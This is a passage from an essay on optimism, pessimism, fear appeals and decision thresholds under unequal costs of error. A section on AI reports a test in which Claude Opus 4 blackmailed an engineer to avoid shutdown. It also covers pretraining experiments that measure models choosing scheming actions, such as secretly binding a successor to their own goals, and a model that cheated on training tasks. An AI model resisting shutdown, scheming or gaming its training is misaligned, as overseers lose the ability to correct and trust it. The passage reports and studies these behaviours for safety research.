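Observers made the same mistake under several conditions. In one experiment, 60 new observers learned exactly how optimistic each group in the age-guessing test had been, but still expected a gap of 14 points. In another, the researchers found that observers were not merely repeating the figures of 70% and 30%. Nine students then estimated the maths scores of 99 people from a list of facts about each, and gave optimism more weight than its actual connection with the scores justified.

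In the Waldo test, the optimists searched for 15.0 minutes and the pessimists for 12.4. Fradera (2015), in *People are overly optimistic about the benefits of optimism*, reports that optimists persisted about 20% longer and did about 5% better, though the 5% could have been due to chance. Observers had expected optimists to do 33% better, but had expected only a small difference in search time. They overestimated the effect of optimism on results and underestimated its effect on persistence.

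Tenney and colleagues describe an older experiment that followed the same pattern. Researchers used false feedback to raise or lower 64 students' confidence at a word task. The more confident students attempted more problems but did not solve more of them.

These experiments don't rule out that optimism sometimes helps. The age-guessing results are compatible with anything from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of about 9, though not with the 14-point gain that observers expected. The tests were also short and depended heavily on ability. By contrast, a saleswoman who makes 20% more calls will probably sell more. Tenney and colleagues accept that optimism could matter more on tasks where success depends almost entirely on effort, and that it can get people to try things they then succeed at.

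That last benefit is awkward for optimists, because choosing what to try is a decision, and optimism may therefore have its largest effects at the stage where people recommend accuracy. An overly hopeful woman may open a restaurant that thrives, or she may lose her savings on one that a realistic estimate would have shown to be too risky. Tenney and colleagues cite research in which overoptimistic entrepreneurs lost a lot of money.

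In a shorter account of their experiments, Tenney, Logg and Moore suggest that people overrate optimism because they see optimists succeed and credit the optimism, when the optimists may be optimistic only because they know they have the skills.

### Fantasies and obstacles

The psychologist Gabriele Oettingen distinguishes expecting success from fantasising about it. An expectation is a judgement of how likely something is, while a fantasy is a daydream that a person can enjoy without judging how likely it is. In 1991 she and Thomas Wadden reported on 25 obese women in a weight-loss programme. Women who expected to succeed lost more weight over the next year than those who had doubts. But women with the most positive daydreams about being slim lost less than those with more mixed daydreams.

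Oettingen and Doris Mayer later found a similar pattern among graduates looking for work. Those who fantasised most happily about their careers sent out fewer applications, and two years later they had received fewer job offers and were earning less. Graduates with high expectations did better than those with low ones. This may be in large part because their expectations were accurate, since a graduate with excellent marks has reason to expect a job. The poor results of those who fantasised are harder to explain this way.

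In experiments by Oettingen and Heather Kappes, students who pictured an ideal week ahead felt less energetic than other students and got less done. Kappes and Oettingen suggest that a vivid daydream gives people some of the satisfaction of success before they have done any work.

Oettingen's remedy is mental contrasting, in which a person imagines the outcome she wants and then the main obstacle to it. A student might picture passing an exam and then the phone that distracts her every evening. In Oettingen's experiments, this made people with good prospects work harder, while people with poor prospects tended to give up and put their effort elsewhere. Mental contrasting therefore works best for people whose expectations are roughly accurate. If the student wrongly believes she cannot pass, the exercise may lead her to drop the course.

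In 2021 Guoxia Wang and colleagues combined the results of 21 studies that paired mental contrasting with "if–then" plans, such as "if my phone buzzes, then I will put it in the next room". On average the method improved goal attainment by about a third of a standard deviation, a modest but useful amount. Plans of this kind help people even without mental contrasting, so mental contrasting accounts for only part of the improvement.

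### Expecting the worst and preparing for it

Expecting to do badly helps some people perform well. In 1986 Julie Norem and Nancy Cantor described "defensive pessimism", the habit of setting low expectations before a test or a speech, despite a good record, and then thinking through what could go wrong. An anxious lecturer might imagine the projector failing and print her slides. When Norem and Cantor told students with this habit that they should expect to do well, the students did worse. In a later experiment by Norem and Karen Illingworth, defensive pessimists did better at mental arithmetic if they first had time to think about how it might go, whereas optimists did better if they were distracted beforehand.

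This complicates the advice to be optimistic after making a decision. If a cheerful colleague tells her to stop worrying, the lecturer may lose the method that makes her good at lecturing. But when Cantor and Norem followed students through university, the defensive pessimists reported more stress and psychological symptoms by their third year than the optimists did. Worrying without preparing would not have the same benefits, since a lecturer who expects the projector to fail but prints nothing feels worse and is no better prepared.

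Many people make a milder version of this adjustment without thinking of it as a method. In *Is Optimism Always Best?*, Sweeny, Carroll and Shepperd (2006) reviewed the research and found that people tend to become less optimistic when they will soon learn the result, when it matters a lot, when they can easily imagine a bad outcome and when they cannot control it. They argue that optimism prepares people to pursue opportunities, while pessimism prepares them by turning their attention to avoiding a bad result or limiting the damage.

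### Warnings about shared dangers

One person's effort can decide whether she passes an exam, but it makes almost no difference to climate change. Reducing a shared danger like this takes many people, and a common way to get them to act is to frighten them. Researchers use the term "fear appeal" for a message that describes a danger in order to persuade people, such as a picture of a diseased lung on a cigarette packet.

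In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues published a meta-analysis of fear appeals covering 248 samples and more than 27,000 people. On average, the messages moved people's attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by 0.29 standard deviations, so the average person who saw a frightening message was more persuaded than about 61% of those in the comparison groups. The messages worked better when they also assured people that the recommended action was effective and that they could take it. They were also better at prompting a single action, such as getting a vaccination, than a habit that people must keep up. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired.

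A more cautious meta-analysis, published in 2013 by Gjalt-Jorn Peters, Robert Ruiter and Gerjo Kok, included only experiments that varied both the threat and people's confidence in a remedy, and that measured what people then did. In the few studies that qualified, a greater threat changed behaviour only when people had high confidence in the remedy. The usual explanation is that people who see no way to avoid a danger try to reduce their fear instead, for instance by telling themselves that the risk is exaggerated. The meta-analyses differ partly because Tannenbaum and colleagues also counted attitudes and intentions, which are easier to change than behaviour.

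Both findings support pairing warnings with a feasible remedy. A doctor who tells a smoker that he may die of lung cancer should also tell him how to quit and that quitting will lower his risk. Her forecast is grim if he keeps smoking and hopeful if he quits, and both parts can be accurate. This is close to Romer's conditional optimism, in which the good outcome depends on people acting.

### Gloom about the climate

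In a 2024 experiment, Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues compared gloomy messages about climate change with other approaches, testing 11 short interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. In one, participants read alarming information about the effects of climate change, chosen to provoke negative emotions. In another, they wrote a letter to a member of a future generation. The researchers then measured whether participants believed in climate change, supported climate policies and were willing to share information about it on social media. Participants could also have real trees planted by doing a tedious task that involved searching pages of numbers.

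The gloomy message increased sharing by 12.1%, more than any other intervention. The letter raised support for policies the most, by 2.6%. No intervention made people do more of the tree-planting task, and several, including the gloomy message, led people to do less.

A campaigner could therefore conclude that gloomy messages help when the aim is to get people to spread the word but backfire when it is to get them to give up their time. The second conclusion needs some caution, because people who had just spent several minutes on an intervention may have had less patience left for the numbers, whatever the intervention's tone. The experiment also measured responses within a single session, so it cannot show how people react to years of bad news. But it gives reason to distrust any general claim that fear motivates people or stops them from acting.

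### Warnings about AI

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings that AI could cause human extinction distract people from harms it already causes, such as discrimination and misinformation, as critics of these warnings often say. In three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but not less worried about present harms. Across the experiments, people remained more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe.

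In the University of Zurich's announcement of the results, Fabrizio Gilardi said that the public debate "shouldn’t be 'either-or'". A blog post, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, goes further, saying that the claim about distraction "simply is not true". The experiments are strong evidence against that claim when it is about what ordinary people worry about after reading a few headlines. They cannot show whether the two concerns compete for a minister's time or space on a newspaper's front page, which are limited.

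Worry about extinction might also fail to make people act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that campaigns built on existential risk have not produced lasting public mobilisation. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death and have trouble grasping exponential growth or connecting human extinction with their own lives. Drawing on a test of messages with 1,063 people, they recommend talking about nearer harms, such as lost jobs, damage to relationships and poor mental health.

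This is compatible with what Hoes and Gilardi found, because a headline can raise someone's concern without leading them to attend a public meeting. A message test has the same limitation, since a person who says that a message about jobs worries them may not go to the meeting either. Some of the researchers work for organisations that campaign on AI, which gives them practical knowledge of the problem and a stake in the answer. A message about jobs may win support for retraining schemes while doing little for a treaty on superintelligence, so a campaigner who fears extinction cannot simply pick whichever message gets the biggest response.

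Research on fear appeals suggests that warnings about AI may also mobilise few people because they don't give people something to do. A smoker who hears a warning can try to quit immediately, but most people who hear that AI may kill everyone have no obvious next step. If so, campaigners could do more by asking people to do something specific, such as write to a legislator about a particular bill, than by making the warning less frightening.

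### Can gloomy writing make AI worse?

Unlike warnings about smoking, warnings about AI may affect the thing they warn about, because developers train AI systems on text that includes the warnings. A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, first learns by predicting an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet (pretraining). Developers then train it to behave as a helpful and harmless assistant (post-training). If the pretraining text is full of AI systems that lie and resist being switched off, the model may do the same when it writes as an AI assistant. Researchers call this "self-fulfilling misalignment", where misalignment means behaviour that goes against what the developers intended.

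If the effect is large, pessimists about AI could be helping to cause what they fear, even if they persuade every human reader to be careful. News reports in May 2026 made it look large. Anthropic had earlier tested its model Claude Opus 4 in a fictional scenario where it could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Leistner (2026), in *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts*, reported that the company had since traced the model's blackmail attempts to fiction. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) quoted the company as blaming "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation".

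The model chose blackmail in 96% of runs in one version of the scenario. Silicon Canals points out that researchers built this test to tempt the model, so the figure doesn't show how often a model would do this in ordinary use. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) notes that models from several other developers also resorted to blackmail in such tests.

Stories about evil AI may explain where the behaviour came from, but Anthropic also explained why training hadn't removed it. According to the company's *Teaching Claude why*, the post-training meant to make Claude 4 safe consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat. It included no examples of the model using tools to carry out tasks, which is what the model was doing in the blackmail scenario. When researchers repeated a scaled-down version of this training on a smaller model, its rate of misbehaviour fell only slightly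 and soon stopped falling.

Anthropic also found that training a model on documents about its intended principles, together with stories about an AI that behaves well, cut this kind of misbehaviour by more than a factor of three. That is useful to developers, but it doesn't prove that bad stories caused the problem, because a remedy can work without reversing the original cause.

### An experiment with four models

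To measure the stories' effect, researchers need models that differ only in their training text. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four such models in *Alignment Pretraining*. Each had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and was trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

The researchers trained the first model on ordinary web text. For the second, they used a list of blocked terms to remove most discussion of AI and of hostile non-human minds such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. For the third, they added artificial documents about AI systems behaving badly to the ordinary text, and these made up about 1% of the total. For the fourth, they instead added a similar number of documents about AI systems behaving well in difficult situations. The documents included news reports, research papers and science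 fiction.

The researchers then gave each model 4,174 short scenarios and asked it to choose between two actions. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the goals its developers specified or, secretly, to the model's own goals. The artificial documents covered situations similar to those in 2,671 of the scenarios. The researchers held back the other 1,503, drawn from textbooks, to see whether any effect would carry over to situations the documents did not cover.

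The table gives the percentage of answers in which each model chose the bad action, before any post-training.

| What the model read | Scenarios that the documents covered | Scenarios held back |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

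The extra documents about bad behaviour raised the rate slightly, from 45% to 51%, in the scenarios they covered and had no effect in the others, so the model may have learned particular answers without becoming more hostile in general. A model choosing at random would score 50%, so it is hard to tell whether 51% reflects malice or confusion.

The model trained on little text about AI is better evidence that existing writing does harm, because it chose the bad action much less often in both sets of scenarios. But the researchers had removed nearly all discussion of AI, including cheerful and technical writing. So the comparison cannot show how much of the difference was due to warnings, and how much to films about killer robots or everything else people write about AI.

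Adding documents about good behaviour had by far the largest effect, which carried over fully to the scenarios the researchers had held back. Many of these documents described an AI that considers doing something harmful, explains why it would be wrong and chooses the better course. They were not cheerful forecasts that AI will turn out well, and writing them required describing the danger. Tice and colleagues suggest that adding good examples worked better than removing bad ones because removing all text about deception also removes examples of refusing to deceive.

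The results changed again after all four models went through the same post-training. The researchers tested them with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless. In the covered scenarios, the model that had read ordinary text chose the bad action 34% of the time, against 9% for the model that had read about good behaviour. The model that had read extra documents about bad behaviour also did better than the one that had read ordinary text, possibly because a model with a clearer idea of bad behaviour is easier to train out of it.

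That result weakens the case for blaming pessimists, but it depended on timing. When Tice and colleagues added the documents about bad behaviour only near the end of pretraining, some of the harm lasted through post-training. Examples of good behaviour also worked well when added late. A model trained on them only in the last 1% of pretraining chose the bad action 15.2% of the time after post-training, compared with 13.2% for one trained on them throughout.

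### What the experiment means for people who write about AI

Tice and colleagues acknowledge that their tests were simple. Their models were far smaller than the leading commercial ones and could not carry out long tasks, so they measured which of two answers a model chose, not what it would do with real tools. They lacked the resources to train each model several times and see how much the results varied by chance. Their post-training was simpler than what large companies use, and little of it dealt with deception or seizing power. Good examples also failed to prevent a related problem called emergent misalignment, in which a model that learns one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in many other ways.

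Research on emergent misalignment nevertheless supports the idea that models learn from the characters they read about. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic in which a model learned to cheat on its training tasks and then misbehaved more widely. When the researchers had the model read documents that broke the association between this kind of cheating and being bad, the wider misbehaviour disappeared. According to the same paper, Evan Hubinger, also at Anthropic, worries that the problem could become much worse once models start to think of themselves as superhuman AI, because what people have written about superhuman AI is much darker, though nobody can yet test this on a superhuman system.

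Present evidence suggests that training a model on writing about hostile AI can make it behave somewhat worse, especially late in training, but that developers can more than offset the effect with a fairly small number of good examples. Developers also choose the training data, so a company worried about *2001* can leave it out, or add a few million documents about computers that behave better, without asking anyone to stop writing about the dangers of AI. If its critics did stop, the company would lose warnings it might need when deciding whether to release the next model.

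## Should unequal costs of error change what we believe, or only what we do?

A company deciding whether to release a risky product can make two mistakes, and if one is much worse than the other, the company has good reason to guard harder against it. It could do so by exaggerating the danger in its own forecasts, or by estimating the danger accurately and accepting little of it. The terms "optimist" and "pessimist" tend to blur this difference because they cover both what people expect and what they do.

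### The action threshold

Suppose that going ahead brings a gain of B if all is well and a loss of L if there is a disaster, while holding back brings neither. If the probability of disaster is p, the expected value of going ahead (the average result over many such cases) is:

(1 − p) × B − p × L

Holding back is worth 0, so going ahead is better only when this figure is positive, which happens when p is below B ÷ (B + L). That fraction is the action threshold. The threshold is 50% when the gain and the loss are the same size.

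Suppose a technology brings a gain of 1 if it succeeds and a loss of 9 if it fails, so going ahead is worthwhile only if the risk of failure is below 10%. If the true risk is 20% but an optimist thinks it is 5%, he goes ahead and his average result is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 9 = −1.0, compared with 0 if he had held back. If the true risk is 5% but a pessimist thinks it is 20%, she holds back and forgoes an average gain of 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5.

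The expected value of going ahead also equals (B + L) × (threshold − p), which gives these figures more quickly. The expected loss from a wrong choice is therefore (B + L) multiplied by the distance between the true probability and the threshold. For the optimist that is 10 × 0.10, and for the pessimist 10 × 0.05.

With other stakes, the pessimist's mistake can be the worse one. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to apply for a job. Getting it would be worth 4 to her, and a failed application would waste effort worth 1. She should apply unless her chance of failure is above 80%.

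| Gain and loss | Threshold | True risk | Wrong choice | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain 1, loss 9 | 10% | 20% | Going ahead | 1.0 |
| Gain 1, loss 9 | 10% | 5% | Holding back | 0.5 |
| Gain 4, loss 1 | 80% | 60% | Holding back | 1.0 |
| Gain 4, loss 1 | 80% | 90% | Going ahead | 0.5 |

In each pair, the worse mistake is also the one where the true risk is further from the threshold. Mistakes at equal distances are equally bad. With a threshold of 10%, wrongly going ahead at 15% loses 0.5 and wrongly holding back at 5% forgoes 0.5. The two mistakes can be unequal because the true risk can be at most 10 points below this threshold but up to 90 points above it. The pessimist can therefore forgo at most 1 on average, while the optimist can lose as much as 9. The job applicant can forgo at most 4 by not applying and lose at most 1 by applying.

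An error does no harm, at least in that decision, if the estimate and the true risk are on the same side of the threshold. If the threshold is 10% and the true risk is 2%, a pessimist who puts it at 8% still goes ahead, as she should. If the true risk is 60%, an optimist who puts it at 30% still holds back. A small error can change the decision when the true risk is close to the threshold, but then the average loss is small. Someone who mistakes a risk of 11% for 9% wrongly goes ahead, but loses only 0.1 on average.

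People can learn the wrong lesson from experience. An optimist who goes ahead despite a true 20% risk of harm will avoid that harm four times in five. Each time he does, he will have gained something, and the pessimist who advised against going ahead will look foolish.

The formula also treats the decision as final, though a delay may let people learn more about the danger before they commit. It also requires measuring B and L on a single scale, which is hard for a job application and much harder for advanced AI, where people disagree about the size of the gain and the loss as well as the risk.

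### Keeping the costs out of the forecast

A calibrated person uses the costs of error to decide how much risk to accept, but not to estimate the risk. Suppose she would gain 1 if a technology works and lose 9 if it fails, and the true risk of failure is 7%. She should go ahead, because the expected gain is positive whenever the risk is below 10%. If she doubles her estimate to 14% to be safe, she holds back and forgoes an expected gain of 0.3. She has then counted the severity of the loss twice, because the 10% threshold already accounts for it.

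She could avoid counting it twice by leaving her threshold at 50% and multiplying every risk by five. That gives the right answer in this decision, but people use the same forecast for many decisions. A farmer who hears there is a 20% chance of rain may tell himself it is 70% and cover his hay. Covering it is sensible if rain would ruin it. But if he also believes the 70% when he decides whether to water his seedlings, he may leave them dry and lose them. With an accurate forecast, he could cover the hay and water the seedlings.

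Exaggeration gets worse when forecasts pass from one person to another. An engineer who thinks a risk is 2% may report 4% to be safe. Her manager doubles that to 8%, and a minister doubles it again to 16%. If the maximum acceptable risk is 10%, the minister will reject a project that should have been accepted, and none of the three will know how much caution the others added. Optimistic adjustments build up in the same way, as when each contractor on a bridge trims a little off the expected cost.

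Everyday caution seldom depends on exaggerated beliefs. In *The evolution of misbelief* (2009), McKay and Dennett point out that people look before crossing a road even when they are almost sure that no car is coming. They only need to believe that there might be one. If they had to bet their lives on it, they would bet that the road was clear, but they still look because a glance takes a second and a collision could kill them.

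### Snakes, sticks and error management

Some psychologists think evolution has nevertheless given people biased beliefs, because some mistakes harmed our ancestors more than others. Haselton and Nettle (2006) develop this idea, known as error management theory, in *The Paranoid Optimist*. They argue that two seemingly conflicting proverbs, "better safe than sorry" and "nothing ventured, nothing gained", suit different situations. Natural selection should favour animals that raise many false alarms when missing a danger is much worse than a false alarm, and animals that try too often when a failed attempt does little harm and success brings a large benefit.

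Haselton and Nettle's main example is an animal that sees something long and thin in the grass. If the animal moves away from a stick, it wastes 1 unit of energy. If it lets a snake get too close, it may lose 50. By the threshold formula, it should move away whenever the chance of a snake is above 1 in 51, or about 2%. Haselton and Nettle also work out how much evidence the animal should require, assuming that sticks are nine times as common as snakes. It should treat the object as a snake even if what it sees is five times as typical of a stick as of a snake.

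The theory would explain a wide range of findings. People judge approaching sounds to be nearer than receding sounds at the same distance, which gives them more time to get out of the way. Haselton and Nettle also predict that people will be too fearful of outside dangers and too hopeful about what their own efforts can achieve. They cite a meta-analysis of more than 70 studies from nine countries, in which people tended to think their own lives were getting better and life in their country was getting worse. People also think they are less likely than average to have a car accident when driving, but not when they are passengers.

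This resembles Tali Sharot's finding that people are hopeful about their own lives but gloomy about their country, though evolution isn't the only possible explanation. People know their own lives firsthand and learn about their country largely from the news, which reports more disasters than quiet improvements.

Haselton and Nettle also claim that when little is lost by trying, an unrealistically positive belief is better than an unbiased one. Their model shows when an animal should move away from a possible snake, but it doesn't establish this claim about belief, because they define adopting a belief as "behaving or reasoning as if the corresponding proposition were true". An animal that moves away therefore counts as believing the snake is there, even if it would put the chance at 2%.

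The same goes for hopeful beliefs. If applying for a job takes an hour and getting it would be worth 200 hours of effort to the applicant, she should apply whenever her chance is above 1 in 200, even if she is almost sure she will be rejected.

### Biased behaviour with accurate beliefs

McKay and Efferson (2010), in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, made this objection in detail. They distinguish biased behaviour, where someone makes one kind of mistake more often than another, from biased belief, where someone's beliefs depart systematically from what the evidence supports. A winnowing machine, which blows chaff away from wheat, shows biased behaviour without biased belief, because it has no beliefs. If lost wheat costs more than leftover chaff, the operator turns down the blower and accepts more chaff.

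Their human example is the actor George Clooney in a singles bar. Suppose missing a romance would be so much worse for him than a slap in the face that he should approach any woman whose chance of being interested is above 1%. If he knows that 2% of women are interested, he will approach every woman he meets and get slapped 98% of the time. His beliefs are accurate, though someone watching might think him wildly overconfident.

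McKay and Efferson derive the weakest belief that justifies acting to avoid the worse mistake. For a person who always chooses the better option, it is 1 ÷ (1 + z), where z is the cost of the worse mistake divided by the cost of the lesser one. For a risky product, z is L ÷ B, which gives the same action threshold as before, B ÷ (B + L). As z rises, the threshold falls quickly at first and then more slowly, so moderately unequal costs can justify a lot of caution. The threshold is 50% when the costs are equal, 10% when the disaster is nine times as large as the gain, and 1% when it is 99 times as large.

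Behaviour is also weak evidence of belief. A woman who refuses to invest in a mine may think it will probably collapse, or she may think a collapse is unlikely but would ruin her. She may also be unsure how bad a collapse would be and not want to find out. Observers can't tell from her refusal alone whether she is pessimistic about the mine.

Even careful experiments can run into this problem. Andreas Wilke and Clark Barrett had people play a computer game in which they searched for things such as fruit and guessed whether each attempt would succeed. The researchers paid the same amount for every correct guess and charged nothing for wrong ones, so no mistake was worse than another. People still guessed as if successes came in streaks, although the sequence was random. Their guesses don't prove that they held a false belief, because, as McKay and Efferson point out, no way of guessing could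 beat any other in a random sequence. Even a player who knew it was random lost nothing by betting on streaks.

McKay and Efferson accept that a biased belief could help if people could not form accurate ones. When a rock is flying towards someone, it is best to judge correctly when it will arrive and to duck early. If the brain cannot judge the time correctly, an estimate that is too early is better than one that is too late. They suggest that accurate estimates might require too much neural circuitry, but leave it to others to find out whether such limits exist.

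This is most plausible for quick perceptions, which leave no time to weigh costs. It is much less plausible for a company that has months to study a danger and can write down its estimate separately from its threshold for acting.

Johnson and colleagues (2013) later described growing evidence that decision-making biases are adaptive solutions to problems from our evolutionary past. They point out that avoiding risk makes sense for an animal with plenty of food and few dangers, but may not for one close to starvation. This difference comes from the stakes, so a hungry bird that leaves cover to feed may still judge the chance of meeting a hawk exactly as a well-fed bird does.

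### Are any false beliefs useful in themselves?

McKay and Dennett looked for false beliefs that natural selection favoured because the beliefs themselves benefited people. They excluded cautious policies, such as looking before crossing a road, because these don't require a false belief. They also excluded mistakes that are a side effect of a useful system. A smoke detector that gives false alarms is better than one that misses fires, but nobody benefits from the false alarms themselves, and a detector that caught every fire without them would be better still. By the same reasoning, a failed attempt that used few resources is a drawback of trying often, and the mistaken hope behind it isn't valuable in itself.

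After considering delusions, religious beliefs and the placebo effect, McKay and Dennett concluded that only positive illusions met their conditions. In one study they cite, 95% of people rated their partner above the average partner for intelligence, attractiveness, warmth and sense of humour, and in another most parents thought their own child had more good qualities than the average child. Such beliefs might keep couples together and make parents more devoted. But people choose partners whose qualities they like, so many may be right by their own standards. A mother can also be devoted to her son without thinking he is cleverer than his classmates.

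Their evidence on health is more striking. They cite a study from the late 1980s of gay men who had been diagnosed with AIDS about a year earlier. Two-thirds of the men died during the study. Those who scored high on realistic acceptance of death typically died nine months sooner than those who scored low, even after the researchers allowed for age, symptoms and how healthy the men felt. Illusions may help by reducing stress. In another study, healthy adults with flattering views of themselves had lower levels of the stress hormone cortisol and recovered from stress more quickly.

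The AIDS study measured the men's beliefs without trying to change them, so it cannot rule out that some men accepted death because they sensed a decline that the questionnaires missed. The measure also included the statement "I refuse to believe that this problem has happened", which is more about denying the illness than predicting survival. Doctors had little to offer these men, but after effective treatment arrived in the 1990s, a patient who denied his illness could die because he didn't take his pills.

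Other scholars doubted the conclusion for opposite reasons. Wilson and Lynn (2010) thought that useful false beliefs are common but that positive illusions are a weak example of them. Millikan (2010) questioned whether even positive illusions met the conditions that McKay and Dennett set. In their reply, *Our evolving beliefs about evolved misbelief*, McKay and Dennett tried to take a position between critics who saw no convincing evidence for useful false beliefs and those who thought the evidence obvious.

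Even if McKay and Dennett are right, their conclusion gives little guidance about risky decisions. They asked what helped our ancestors survive and have children, and a belief could do that without making anyone happy. The benefits they found also came mostly from feelings and their effects on the body, so a patient's illusion might lower his blood pressure without making him better at choosing a treatment.

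### The pleasure of looking forward

In *Optimal Expectations* (2005), the economists Markus Brunnermeier and Jonathan Parker make a case for optimism based on enjoyment. They assume that people enjoy good things in advance as well as when they happen. A couple who expect a comfortable retirement are happier for it at forty, but if they expect too much, they will save too little. Brunnermeier and Parker ask which beliefs would make people happiest on average over their whole lives, counting both the anticipation and the results.

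It is usually best to be somewhat too optimistic. A slightly optimistic belief brings some pleasure and does little harm, because it leads to a decision almost as good as the best one. Suppose an investor overestimates the chance of a good return by e. With made-up numbers, he might gain 2 × e in pleasure and lose 10 × e² through worse decisions.

| Overestimate | Extra pleasure | Cost of worse decisions | Net result |
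|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 0.10 | 0.025 | +0.075 |
| 10 points | 0.20 | 0.10 | +0.10 |
| 20 points | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 30 points | 0.60 | 0.90 | −0.30 |

In yes-or-no decisions too, the total loss can grow with the square of the error. Suppose someone faces many such decisions with similar stakes, and the level of risk at which she should switch from yes to no is spread evenly from low to high. If she underestimates risks by 2 points, she will rarely choose wrongly, and she will lose little when she does. If she underestimates them by 20 points, she will make ten times as many wrong choices and lose ten times as much on each, on average, so her total loss will be a hundred times as large.

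In Brunnermeier and Parker's model, the entire benefit of optimism comes from anticipation. Any change in behaviour caused by a distorted belief lowers wellbeing. Investors may buy something like a lottery ticket, which loses money on average, because owning one lets them dream of winning. They may also put too much into an investment that a realist would buy in moderation.

This is probably the best formal defence of Musk's remark about quality of life, and it has some support. Brunnermeier and Parker note that people tend to make more accurate forecasts when they have more to lose from a mistake. In de Meza and Dawson's survey of household finances, distress was lowest among people who were slightly too hopeful. But the model leaves out disappointment. In it, an investor who expected to double his money enjoys a 10% return no less than one who expected 5%. Allowing for disappointment would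 reduce the best amount of optimism, perhaps to almost none.

Brunnermeier and Parker also assume that optimists suffer the consequences of their own bad decisions, which keeps the optimism small. If the harm falls on other people, the believer has less reason to be accurate. Clifford's shipowner had insurance, so if only his happiness counts, he was better off believing that the ship was sound. Once the passengers' lives count too, a realistic belief would have been far better, because it would have kept the ship in port.

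### The shipowner and the climber

Clifford concluded in "The Ethics of Belief" that it is always wrong to believe something without sufficient evidence. James thought that obeying this rule could get a person killed. *Self-Verifying Beliefs* (Lee, 1999) reproduces James's example of a climber in the Alps who can escape only by making "a terrible leap", but has never tried such a jump and has no evidence that he can do it. Confidence will steady his feet and he may succeed, but if he is full of doubt, he will hesitate until he is exhausted, jump in despair and fall.

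The climber's belief can affect the jump, but the shipowner's belief could not strengthen his hull. James had cases like the climber's in mind when he wrote "Faith in a fact can help create the fact", a line that Epoché Magazine (2026) quotes in connection with religious faith. The climber is also risking only his own life and has no time to gather evidence, whereas the shipowner could have had the ship inspected.

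In *The Will to Believe*, James argues for a right to adopt "a believing attitude in religious matters" even where logic does not compel it. He limits this right to important choices that a person cannot avoid and that evidence cannot settle. By that standard he could have condemned the shipowner as firmly as Clifford did, since an inspection might have settled the question.

### When a belief makes itself true

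A simple formula shows how far the climber's confidence can help him. Let b be the chance of success that he believes he has, and suppose that his actual chance is:

0.4 + 0.4 × b

His chance of landing safely is 40% if he is certain he will fall and 80% if he is certain he will make it. Confidence therefore doubles his chance, but still leaves a 20% risk of falling.

Suppose he starts by believing that his chance is 40%. Merely believing this gives him a chance of 56%, so he is too pessimistic. If he notices and raises his estimate to 56%, his chance rises to about 62%. He can go on correcting his estimate in smaller and smaller steps until it stops changing. To find where it stops, set the belief equal to the chance:

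b = 0.4 + 0.4 × b, so b = 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or about 67%

If the climber believes he has a 67% chance of making the jump, his chance will be 67%. Clifford would have no reason to object to this belief if the climber knew from past jumps how much confidence helps him, because the evidence would support it. The calibrated belief is then much more hopeful than the 40% he started with.

If he believes his chance is 90%, his actual chance rises to 76%. His belief is still 14 points too high, but if he has to jump, it gives him a better chance than the accurate belief does. Accuracy and survival conflict here, and James was right that survival matters more.

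The result changes if the climber has an alternative to jumping. Suppose he could wait for a rescue party that would save him with a probability of 80%. If he accurately believes that his chance of landing the jump is 67%, he waits. If he believes it is 90%, his confidence raises his actual chance to 76%, but it also leads him to jump when waiting would be safer.

Overconfidence can improve a climber's chances even when he could wait instead of jumping. If the rescue party had only a 70% chance of saving him, the accurate climber would still wait, while the overconfident one would jump and have a 76% chance. But neither could plan to benefit this way, because a climber who knew that believing 90% would give him a 76% chance would no longer believe 90%. Someone else might raise his confidence for him, as when a guide tells a frightened client "you'll clear it easily". The guide should first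 work out the real odds and decide whether the client ought to jump.

The formula also assumes a large benefit from confidence. An extra 10 points of belief add 4 points to the real chance, whereas Tenney, Logg and Moore found much smaller effects, if any, in their tests.

Sometimes more than one belief would come true if a person held it. A shy man who expects people at a party to dislike him may stand in a corner and say nothing, and they take him for unfriendly. If he expects them to like him, he talks to them and they do. Before he arrives, the evidence may not favour either forecast, because what happens depends on which one he adopts. James's argument works well here because the man can choose the hopeful belief without ignoring any evidence, and it will turn out to be accurate.

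Other beliefs make themselves less true. A shipowner who is sure that his ship is sound may skip the repairs that would have made it sound. Suppose the chance that the ship is safe is 0.9 − 0.4 × b, where b is the chance he gives it of being safe. If he believes 90%, he does little maintenance and the real chance is 54%. If he believes 30%, he has the hull checked and the real chance rises to 78%. His belief matches the real chance only at about 64%, and any higher belief is too optimistic. Confidence helps the climber, who has nothing left to do but jump, but it can keep the shipowner from doing work that would make his ship safer.

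### Hope and resolve without a higher forecast

James's climber may not need a false forecast to steady his feet. A footballer taking a penalty can know that players miss about one in four and still strike the ball without hesitating. Once he has decided where to aim, he no longer needs the figure and can stop thinking about it. The climber could likewise accept that his chance is 67%, decide to jump, and then give the jump his full attention.

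Hope can support this kind of resolve, because people can hope for something without thinking it likely. The philosopher Mara van der Lugt argues in *Hopeful Pessimism* (2025) that pessimism about the future need not lead to resignation. Someone who expects the climate to get much worse can keep campaigning because some things are worth defending, whatever the odds. The Czech playwright and president Václav Havel also distinguished hope from optimism, describing hope as a certainty that something makes sense, however it turns out.

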